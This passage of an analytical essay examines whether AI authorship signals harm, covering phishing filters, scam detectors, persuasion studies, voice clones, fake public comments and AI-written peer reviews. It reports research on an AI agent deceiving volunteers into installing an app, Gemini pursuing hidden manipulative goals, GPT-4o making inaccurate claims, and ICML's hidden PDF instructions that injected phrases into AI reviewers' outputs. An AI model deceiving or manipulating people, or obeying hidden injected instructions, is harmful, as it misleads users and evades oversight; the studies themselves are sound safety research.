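Hao and colleagues' figures cover only unwanted and malicious email, so the rate of AI use in honest writing has to come from other sources. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated 10.86% of the articles on the blogs of 246 Fortune 500 companies. It warns that some of the writers may only have used AI to polish their own work. That distinction hardly matters for a mail filter, because a strict rule against AI text could also block a polished email. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages in August 2026, described earlier, was about 24%.

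Neither figure measures email. Heiding and colleagues give some indirect evidence that honest use is widespread. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and Google has been building Gemini into Gmail. Gemini has over 650 million monthly users. But the number of users doesn't show what share of their emails they write with AI.

If honest email is AI-written as often as blogs are, AI authorship is 4.7 times as likely in spam as in honest email (51 ÷ 10.86), and 1.3 times as likely in business email compromise. Using the web figure instead gives ratios of 2.1 and 0.6. These ratios are very rough because they compare emails with web pages and April 2025 with later dates. But they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for AI authorship to be as informative as a good reading of the content. The best model in Lu and Butler's test was about 186 times as likely to flag a scam text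 as a harmless one.

### Classifiers that mistake AI style for harm

A filter can penalise AI-written text even if nobody designed it to. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed how this happens with news in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They took true and false human-written stories from two fact-checking collections, one of them mostly celebrity gossip, had ChatGPT write more false ones, and trained ten classifiers to separate true from false. All the AI-written stories in the training data were false, so a classifier could label them correctly by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style.

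On the gossip collection, the classifier RoBERTa-Large caught 99.9% of the false stories written by ChatGPT but only 78% of those written by people. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories. RoBERTa-Large accepted as true 81% of the true stories written by people but only 24% of the paraphrased ones. The other nine classifiers accepted between 31% and 58% of the paraphrased stories.

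Adding AI-paraphrased true stories to the training data largely fixed this. RoBERTa-Large now accepted 91% of such stories, and the share of human-written false stories it caught rose from 78% to 84%. So the classifier got better at judging harm once it could no longer infer the answer from authorship. The experiment used one 2023 chatbot and small classifiers, but an email filter could acquire the same bias if most of the AI-written examples in its training data were phishing.

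It is less clear how far this applies to the large models that now do much of this work. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which detectors relied on shortcuts such as sentiment, style and topic, and did much worse when researchers manipulated those features. The paper also examines why language models doubt true entertainment stories. It considers style a plausible explanation but not a sufficient one, since a model might instead distrust the whole genre. To separate these explanations, the study rewrites true entertainment stories in the style of hard news.

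*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* reports a small test of AI-written emails, including only 63 phishing emails, sent to accounts with three large providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of the phishing emails but also marked 58% to 66% of the legitimate ones as spam, so a Yahoo flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Outlook let through all the legitimate emails and 96% of the phishing emails. Yahoo may have reacted to the AI style or to something else, such as an unfamiliar sending account. Finding out would require sending matching human-written emails from the same accounts.

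AI style can also help phishing evade detection. In *SoK*'s tests, the detector SecureNet was more likely to miss AI-written phishing with a friendly tone, while two other detectors were more likely to catch it.

### When AI authorship is unusual

As the first row of the table shows, authorship is worth knowing when honest senders in that setting almost never use AI. Suppose a manager uses AI for one in a hundred of her emails, and 14% of the criminals who impersonate her use it. An AI-written email in her name then has a likelihood ratio of 14. If the starting probability of fraud is 1%, it rises to about 12%, which is a good reason to phone her before paying an invoice, but not to delete the email.

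This depends on the detector being nearly perfect. If it also flagged 2.5% of human-written emails, as Pangram did with very short restaurant reviews, the ratio would fall to about 4.6 and the chance of fraud to 4.5%. Most of the frauds would also lack this sign, and it would stop being useful once the manager began using AI regularly.

Signs of AI helped analysts examining a phishing campaign in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft*, criminals used a small business's compromised email account to send fake file-sharing notices to organisations in the United States. They addressed the emails to the account itself and hid the real targets in the Bcc field. The attachment was named to look like a six-page PDF, but it was an SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. It sent the reader to a fake version of a CAPTCHA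 page, which normally checks whether a visitor is human.

Microsoft (2025) blocked a phishing campaign and concluded that AI had probably written the code in the file it used. The code used business terms to disguise what it did. Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI tool for security analysts, assessed the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch". TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks phishing scam which used AI-generated code to trick users* lists wordy names and generic comments among the signs of AI authorship.

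Many honest programmers use AI, so wordy names and generic comments aren't suspicious in themselves. The code was unusual for its setting, since an ordinary picture of a document doesn't need elaborate scripts. The misleading file name, the hidden recipients and the fake CAPTCHA would have been just as suspicious if a person had written every line. The AI style helped analysts understand the attack, but a filter could have blocked it without knowing who wrote the code.

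### Tagging phishing as the model writes it

Developers could make authorship far more informative by marking only the harmful output. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer give an open model extra training before releasing it. The training examples pair phishing requests with answers that contain a hidden tag, so the model learns to insert the tag whenever it writes phishing. The training also limits how much the model's parameters and ordinary answers can change, so that honest users notice no difference.

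A normal watermark appears in both the genuine customs notice and the parcel fraud, but Paladin's tag should appear only in the fraud, so finding it would be strong evidence of harm. In effect, the model applies a request test while it writes and passes the result to the mail filter. Pang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and report over 90% accuracy in detecting phishing, or 85% with what they call implicit tags. Checking for a tag took about 1% as long as comparable methods.

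Pang and colleagues designed the tags to survive further training, because a criminal can download a model and retrain it, which can remove safety training and watermarks. But criminals can keep using the untagged models they already have, and the tag depends on the model recognising phishing. *SoK* describes criminals who present the task as ordinary work or spread it over several requests, asking first for a harmless email and later for the payment details. A request for a polite parcel notice with a space for a link could come from a courier, so a model that tagged such requests would also tag honest notices.

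### Whether AI-written phishing works better

Authorship might still matter if AI-written phishing fooled more people, because each message a filter missed would then do more damage. Experiments that sent simulated phishing to people give mixed results. The table shows the share of people who clicked.

| Test | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 112 people | 30–44% | 69–79% |
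| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people, personalised emails | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, same email to everyone | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised emails | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The first two tests come from the same research group. In the 2024 publication, GPT-4 did much worse than people who followed the V-Triad rules. In the 2026 publication, fully automated emails did as well as those by human experts, and both did far better than ordinary phishing, which 12% of people clicked. Each group had only about 25 people, so a moderate difference between AI and experts could easily have gone unnoticed.

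In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university, who had been told to expect phishing training. To write personalised emails, open models searched the web for each person's address, summarised the results and chose a relevant topic, such as a conference. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same for 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The researcher's emails did much better, even allowing for the small group. The two generic emails did about equally well, but one was a password reset and the other a survey invitation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

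In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared phishing emails written by AI and by communications professionals at a university with about 9,000 employees. The emails imitated messages from a colleague's hacked account. Overall, the AI-written emails were as effective as the professionals', and they did significantly better when they referred to current events at the university. People who entered their details said they did so mainly because of who the email seemed to come from, how relevant it was and how urgent it sounded, all of which a person or an AI can supply.

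In Czybik and colleagues' test, personalisation made a bigger difference than authorship. It nearly tripled the click rate for AI-written emails and raised it almost sixfold for human-written ones. AI's biggest effect is to make the emails cheaper to produce. The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 personalised emails, which 24 people clicked. The models wrote to 3,310 people at about three cents each, and 330 clicked. A criminal with AI can therefore do more harm overall, even though each email is less convincing.

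## When does judging by the request fail?

AI authorship is weak evidence of harm, but judging content by what it asks of the reader can also fail. This can happen when honest and fraudulent senders ask for the same thing, when the request comes weeks after the first message, when the content asks for nothing, or when an honest sender has good reason to hurry the reader.

### Honest messages that make the same request

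Judging by the request fails when an honest message and a scam ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. A bank that suspects fraud may text a customer about a £240 payment and ask them to call if they didn't make it. A criminal can copy that text and change only the phone number. After an earthquake, a charity may say that a donor will double every gift made before midnight, and a fake charity can say so too. The same problem caused Gemini's false alarms on honest emails in PhishFuzzer, which fell by almost half once the model had the senders and links.

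Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, measured how much more often their detector wrongly flags honest conversations that resemble scams. It caught 98.4% of 128 scam conversations and wrongly flagged 2.7% of 150 harmless ones, most of which were ordinary chats. They then wrote 76 honest conversations that open the way scams do, such as bank alerts, messages from recruiters and requests for help from relatives. These contained no links or phone numbers, so the detector had to judge by the conversation alone. It flagged five of them, or 6.6%.

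The detector was therefore about 37 times as likely to flag a scam as a conversation in the first harmless set, but only 15 times as likely to flag a scam as an honest look-alike. If 1% of conversations were scams, the chance that a flagged one was a scam would be 27% if the rest were like the first harmless set and 13% if they were like the look-alikes. The researchers deliberately made the look-alikes difficult, which may exaggerate the problem. But a single text from a bank may be harder to judge, because it lacks the kind of ending that showed each of these conversations was harmless.

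People find honest messages even harder to judge than scams. When 100 volunteers judged 12 conversations without help, they recognised the scams 73.5% of the time but judged the honest conversations safe only 49.5% of the time.

The best solution to this problem is to check the sender. Adnan and colleagues' detector extracts the links, email addresses and phone numbers that a message gives for contacting its sender. If the message also names a company, it looks up the company's official website and contact details to see whether they match. Without this step, the detector caught just as many scams but flagged 10 of the 150 harmless conversations instead of 4.

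Comparing a link with the company's real website also works better than looking it up in a list of known bad links. Lu, Butler and colleagues submitted 31,288 links from scam messages to VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal had no earlier analysis of 22,344 of them (71%), and the share rose to 90% for links from 2025. Checking against the company's own website can expose a fake on its first day, but only if the message names an organisation. Criminals can also fake the number a text appears to come from.

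A reader can get around this by using a second channel, such as calling the number printed on their bank card or typing in the charity's web address, because the criminal controls the message but not the bank's switchboard. This also works for people who are bad at spotting scams. In the same survey, 83 of the 100 volunteers said they would pause and verify an urgent request through an official or known channel, while 17 chose something riskier, such as paying quickly or keeping the request secret. Both groups got about 61% or 62% of their judgements right. The riskier group was small and the situation was hypothetical, but the result suggests that recognising scams and responding safely are separate skills.

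### Requests that come late or in pieces

Checking a request through a second channel helps less when it comes from a stranger, because the reader has no trusted number to call. Romance-baiting scams begin with a stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked into the work, and with five scam victims.

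The scam has three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. It starts with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile. Over weeks or months of daily messages, the scammer builds a friendship or romance and occasionally mentions successful investments. The victim hears about a fake cryptocurrency platform only in the last stage. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on the first two stages and then handed the victim to senior colleagues. The workers also moved promising targets to encrypted apps early. So the worker who builds the trust doesn't ask for the money, and the request may never appear on the dating site where the conversation started.

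All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent, built mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors and delays to its replies. Both partners followed a similar plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people).

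That gap is weak evidence that AI outperforms professional scammers, because the human partners had only six hours of training and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. But the experiment shows that an AI can keep up this kind of relationship for a week. Some volunteers briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

The researchers then ran three content filters on 250 AI-written romance scam conversations that covered only the first two stages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of them, compared with 97.6% of a set of tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but the researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter had labelled affectionate teasing as harassment. None of the three filters flagged any of the romance conversations for a valid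 reason.

OpenAI's filter and the third one, from Google, caught no tax scams, but the test put both at a disadvantage because they screen for abuse rather than fraud. Llama Guard's results are more informative. It did well when the text contained a demand and failed when the scammer hadn't made one yet.

### What reading the whole conversation gains and costs

A detector can do better if it keeps track of earlier messages. Adnan and colleagues' system keeps a summary of who the sender claims to be, what has changed in their story and where the conversation seems to be heading. It writes the first summary after three messages, then updates it every five messages if nothing looks wrong, or every two if the threat seems high. The researchers tested the system on 83 real romance frauds, with a median length of 469 messages, and compared it with simpler methods.

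| What the detector used | Romance frauds detected |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 48.2% |
| The whole conversation, read once at the end | 97.6% |
| A running summary, with checks on single messages | 100% |

A man might say in the first week that he is a wealthy surgeon, then ask in the eighth for help with a hospital bill. The last six messages show only a friend in trouble, but the summary also shows that his story has changed and that he and the recipient have never met.

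The 100% calls for some caution because this collection contains no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well. The system also raised its first alarm at a median of six messages, usually long before any request for money, so it was probably reacting to the stranger's behavior. That would explain why all four of its false alarms in the set of 150 harmless conversations, and two of the five among the look-alikes, were unusually long wrong-number chats. On a dating site, where almost everyone is a friendly stranger, it might flag far more honest people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no honest conversations from the channels scammers use.

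Waiting for stronger evidence should reduce false alarms, but it leaves less time to warn the victim. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They tested whether models could tell when the scammer was about to start the final stage, such as asking for payment. When each model's threshold was set to give a premature alarm on 10% of the earlier turns, the first alarm came an average of 1.3 to 2.0 turns before the final stage. A method that only counted turns gave 1.8 turns of warning, so the models gained little or no warning time from the words. All these conversations were scams, so the 10% doesn't show how often the models would flag honest people.

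*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a detector for customer-service conversations in which people describe a possible scam. It is designed to give no verdict until telling evidence appears, which excludes the greetings and identity checks. That delay suits a helpline, where the customer has already asked for help. A filter on a messaging app that waited as long might warn the victim only after they had paid.

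Reading whole conversations also reduces privacy. Romance chats contain family details, money worries and intimate disclosures, and a detector has to read genuine chats to find the fraudulent ones. The other person in the chat may not have agreed to this. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the users' devices can read the messages.

Adnan and colleagues chose models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so that private chats don't have to go to an AI company. But their main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. A model with 72 billion is still too large, and it detected the romance frauds later, at message 15 on average instead of message 9. Rereading the full history every few messages takes about 2.1 million tokens per romance conversation, and the running summary cuts this to 94,000. The privacy problem remains, because even a short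 summary of someone's love life and finances is sensitive.

The least intrusive arrangement would be for users to submit a conversation themselves when someone they have never met mentions money, but a victim who already trusts the scammer may see no reason to do that.

### Content that asks for belief

A false news story or a piece of propaganda may ask readers only to believe it. There is then no requested action to judge, and a request test can only check for manipulation tactics.

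The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that judging content by what it asks of the reader would miss a lot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models, and randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible raised people's agreement with their position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to provide facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experiences.

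The number of factual claims explained much of the difference in persuasion between strategies. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. A filter for fear, flattery or false deadlines would flag little in a polite message full of statistics.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run such a filter, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came close in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as turning a participant against a policy, and counted how often its replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions told Gemini to use them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Gemini changed more minds than a set of information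 cards did under both sets of instructions, and the researchers found no significant difference in persuasion between the two.

So even a filter that recognised every cue would have let through 91% of the replies from the second version, which was about as persuasive as the first. Judging whole conversations would catch more, since about 37% of conversations with five such replies would contain at least one cue if cues occurred independently. But the presence of a cue would still not be good evidence that a conversation had done more to change someone's mind. The cues did matter for some other topics. When participants chose between food supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences.

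A false statistic also looks just like a true one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 81% of the claims were accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, but only 62% of them were accurate, so a typical conversation contained nine or ten inaccurate claims. The falsehoods seem to have resulted from making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

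The best reply is to check the claims against sources outside the message. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a model that could search the web, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to pick out claims for a person to review, but not to delete posts automatically. Fact-checking would also miss an argument that uses only true but carefully selected facts, which most people would call ordinary politics.

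A forum could also limit how much an AI can say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and typing speed, it tied with debaters who had received coaching. A forum could enforce such a limit without recognising any tactic, but a length limit for everyone would also restrict people who want to explain something carefully.

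### Legitimate urgency and over-blocking

Messages that pressure the reader can be honest. A flood warning might read, "The river is rising quickly. Leave your home now." It uses fear, urgency and official authority to demand immediate action. Charities make people feel guilty about children who have no food, and political campaigns warn that an election will be close and time is running out.

Akbulut and colleagues count only a *false* sense of urgency as manipulative, but a filter can't tell from the text of a flood warning whether there is a flood. Treating all urgency as suspicious will block the warnings that people most need, while assuming it is genuine will let scams through.

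Such a filter would also affect a great deal of lawful speech. Political campaigns now send billions of text messages in each election cycle. Lu, Butler and colleagues note that working spam filters usually keep their error rates below 1%, but even a 1% error rate would block 10 million of every billion messages. A tactic filter would probably silence a group campaigning about a dangerous medicine more often than a group defending the status quo, because the first group has more reason to sound alarmed.

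Being good at asking for money isn't evidence of fraud either. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising real donations for Save the Children. The money went to a real charity, even though an unusually persuasive AI that asks strangers for money sounds like a scam.

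A filter can reduce this harm by treating pressure as a reason to check a message rather than to block it. A phone network could let authenticated flood warnings through, however frightening they are. For other messages, it could require a second warning sign before blocking, such as a payment page that doesn't belong to the charity named in the message.

When doubt remains, a warning does less damage than a block because the reader can still see the message. In a second study by Adnan and colleagues, 45 people used the scam detector on example conversations. They chose a safe action after 87% of its scam warnings, and after two-thirds of the warnings they disagreed with. They weren't risking their own money, so real behaviour may differ. A mistaken "possible scam" label on an evacuation notice could still delay someone who needs to leave immediately.

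Judging a message by its request requires facts from outside the message. Whether people should obey a flood warning depends on what the river is doing and who sent the warning. A bank's text is safe if the number belongs to the bank. A new friend's request for help with a hospital bill can be understood only alongside weeks of earlier messages, and the reliability of a political statistic depends on its source.

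## When is it the authorship that does the harm?

Some content seems wrong because of who or what made it, such as a cloned voice, thousands of comments attributed to people who never wrote them, a peer review that the reviewer didn't write, or a picture of something that never happened. People often blame AI for all four. We can test whether AI is the problem by imagining that a hired human did the same job and asking whether it would still be wrong. The fake parcel text is still fraud if a scammer pays a copywriter to write it, so AI authorship isn't what makes it wrong.

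This hired-human test shows what is wrong with something, but not how common it will be. Paying people to write 20,000 letters is expensive, but an AI can write them for almost nothing, so AI can make a rare abuse common. AI authorship can also be good evidence of a wrong without being the wrong itself, as a broken window can be evidence of a burglary.

### Cloned voices and faces

In 2015 and 2016, a gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. They sat behind an official-looking desk in silicone masks of his face and asked wealthy people for money by video. According to DW's *France* (2020), the Turkish businessman Inan Kirac wired the gang $47 million because he thought he was paying a ransom for journalists held hostage in Syria.

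Criminals in Italy used almost the same story in early 2025, but with an AI-generated voice. They posed as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff, and phoned some of Italy's richest people, including Giorgio Armani, to ask for around €1 million to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East (D'Alessandro, *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*, 2025). One businessman paid nearly that much, and the police later found and froze the money (Reuters, *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice*, 2025).

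In both cases the victims were deceived about who was asking, so the wrong remains when the impersonator uses a mask instead of AI. The masked men took far more money, but AI impersonation can also cause large losses. Fortune (2024) reported that an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals $25.6 million in 15 transfers after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues.

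AI makes this kind of fraud easier, because a convincing human mimic is hard to find and can only be on one call at a time. Voice clones also work well on people who don't know the speaker. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of comparisons. They recognised only about 60% of the cloned voices as the work of AI. People who know the speaker well may do better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that such experiments use unfamiliar voices, while people have detailed memories of how their partners and friends sound. An entrepreneur who has only heard a minister on television has little to compare the call with.

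A detector for synthetic voices could still be useful on phone calls. Few honest callers use a cloned voice, so a clone of the boss's voice would be strong evidence of fraud, much stronger than AI wording in an email. But the detector would miss a human mimic, and it would wrongly flag someone who has lost their voice to illness and speaks through a clone of it. Checking the caller's identity by phoning the person they claim to represent avoids both errors, and would also have exposed a man in a mask. One of Crosetto's friends phoned him to ask why his secretary had called, and Crosetto's staff confirmed that nobody had.

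Most online fraud still doesn't involve AI as far as the victims know. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime. The real share is probably higher, since victims who never suspected AI wouldn't report it.

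### Comments, reviews and personas that imitate a crowd

A comment supporting a new power plant is harmless, and so is a review praising a kettle. The harm comes when one campaign sends thousands of them and officials or shoppers think thousands of people agree. The same applies when one person runs 50 social media personas. Hiring people to type the messages would create the same false impression.

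New Mexico provides a measured case. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 public comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports three suspicious groups:

| Comments | Number | What linked them |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | The same form letter, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses |
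| Mostly opposing the permit | About 4,700 | Only 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

If the groups don't overlap, they make up at least 84% of the comments. Torrez concluded that a substantial share did not come from members of the public acting on their own. But he wrote that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended.

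None of these findings required knowing whether AI wrote the comments, and an AI-text detector could have been misleading. If a public relations officer wrote the form letter, a perfect detector would pass all 10,000 copies as human writing but flag a resident who asked a chatbot to help with a genuine objection.

Some of the alleged wrongdoing involved hired human canvassers. Source NM interviewed three residents who had told the project's canvassers that they were sceptical or opposed. The residents said the canvassers asked for their email addresses to send more information, and that they soon received emails thanking them for commenting on the permit. Oracle replied that the project trained its outreach teams to ensure only willing residents submitted comments. It acknowledged allegations about "a small number of submissions" and said the project's website had also forwarded hundreds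 of comments from opponents.

Coordination isn't always wrong either. Unions, churches and environmental groups have long given supporters a letter to sign, and the people who sign may mean every word. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that distinguished between template comments sent with and without the named person's agreement. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments that supported a proposed rule on American retirement accounts and followed five templates. This would have been acceptable if the people named had agreed to send them, but some of the names belonged to people who had died, and in five other cases people said that neither they nor their relatives had submitted the comment.

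People can fake a crowd without writing any text. Marcum and Haddad (2026) found in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the US government's comment website let anyone who attached a file enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999. When they tested this on one proposal, its displayed total rose from 310 comments to over a million by the next day. On another proposal, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true number was about 164,000. The government fixed the problem in September 2026 by removing the question from the form.

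AI makes coordination harder to detect, though, because it can word every letter differently. A campaign against a 2025 proposal to phase out gas appliances in Southern California sent more than 20,000 messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing custom letters. The air quality board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. Despite its headline, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency never definitively concluded that AI wrote the messages.

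The agency contacted about 175 of the named senders to ask whether they had written to it. Only five replied, and three said they had not. That is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the other 20,000 messages. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of named senders who hadn't written could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people angry that their names had been misused may have been more likely to reply.

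An AI-text detector could help as a first step in a case like this. If a technical proposal that would normally attract a handful of comments receives 20,000, and nearly all look AI-written, one organisation may have produced them. The agency would then need to check timestamps and internet addresses, and contact a larger sample of commenters. These checks could also reveal a campaign written by people.

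A California bill introduced in February 2026 would instead let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Its author, state senator Christopher Cabaldon, argues that the effort of commenting used to show officials how much people cared. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists public comments and product reviews among 50 activities that AI has made easier in this way. Officials do lose useful information, but excluding AI-written comments is a poor remedy. It could silence someone who needs help writing in English, and a company could still pay people to send comments. Verifying that each commenter is a real person who agreed to the submission would deal with both problems, but some people won't comment if they have to hand over personal details. Asking only for a postcode is less intrusive, but a campaign with a mailing list probably has the postcodes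 too.

### Peer reviews and exams

Authorship matters more when someone presents work as their own judgement. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference expect an expert to read it and give an opinion. If the reviewer secretly has an AI write the review, the researchers don't get the judgement they were promised, even if the review is good. The same is true if the reviewer secretly pays a human ghostwriter, so the harm depends on whether the named person did the work.

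People don't seem to apply this standard consistently. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), volunteers produced a postcard from New York with varying amounts of AI help and decided how to label its authorship. A second experiment compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Writers were less likely to disclose help from an AI than from a person, according to the summary in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). A conference that relies on reviewers to disclose their AI use will therefore miss many cases.

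The scale of the problem became clear in late 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that he asked for help on social media and the company behind the Pangram detector responded. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram classified about 21% of roughly 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

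ICLR's rules allowed AI help as long as reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the organisers couldn't treat every AI-written sentence as an offence. ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs were to treat a flag as one possible sign of a poor review, much like excessive brevity. The organisers called detection accuracy "far from perfect" and did not want to punish reviewers for using an AI's wording if their judgement was sound. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) supports that caution, as it found that AI text is difficult to identify in an individual review.

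ICLR said it would reject submissions whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. It also looked for references to publications that don't exist, which AI models sometimes invent. The software it used wrongly flagged many references, including some where authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal. This check didn't require knowing whether AI wrote the paper, since a made-up reference is just as bad if a person made it up.

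The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a stricter approach in 2026. Its Policy A banned AI entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The ban applied only to people who had chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy. Those who used AI anyway broke their promise by doing so, which makes this the clearest example of a decision that needs an authorship test.

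*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught offenders without an AI-text detector. The organisers put an instruction in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person wouldn't see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers picked at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the reviewer hadn't just been commenting on the hidden instruction.

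The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, because 398 of the offenders were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. The 1% can't be compared with ICLR's 21%, because ICML's method covered only reviewers under the ban and caught only those careless enough to give the PDF to a model and copy out its answer.

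ICML's method is much less likely than an AI-text detector to accuse an innocent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under Policy A at 0.0001. A detector's false positive rate applies to each review separately, so if people wrote 60,000 of ICLR's reviews, a detector with a rate of 0.0001 would wrongly flag about six of them.

The penalty could still hurt innocent people, because a rejected paper may have several authors who had nothing to do with the offending review. ICML did not judge the quality of the AI-written reviews. Some scientists objected to the hidden instructions, according to The Transmitter, though Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, said he had found "overwhelming support" for them. The method will probably catch fewer people now that reviewers know about it.

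A third conference, NeurIPS, applied a detector to papers rather than to reviews. It announced that it would reject 178 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, 18.4% of the total, after checking them with Pangram. It asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, one rejected researcher disputed the decision, ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs, and got scores of 24% to 69% AI-generated text. Those scores don't prove that either the detector or the rejection was wrong, because the chairs may have used AI too.

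Pangram often flags human writing that an AI has polished, so the main danger for honest authors is that a conference mistakes editing for ghostwriting. A conference can get better evidence of who did the thinking by asking for drafts and notes, or by having the author explain the argument. NeurIPS's request to the 123 authors was fairer than a rejection based on a score.

An exam is supposed to show what a student can do, and an essay written by a chatbot or a paid graduate defeats that purpose. An AI detector can catch only the chatbot's essay. Supervising the exam, or asking the student to explain the essay in person, guards against both.

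### Images offered as a record of events

A photograph of a flooded street is evidence because a camera recorded the scene. An AI-generated picture of the same street proves nothing about the flood, even if it looks exactly right. The hired-human test gives a mixed result here. Someone who fakes the flood by hand in an image editor misleads people just as badly, so what matters is whether the picture records the event. But knowing that an AI generated the whole scene is enough to tell that it doesn't.

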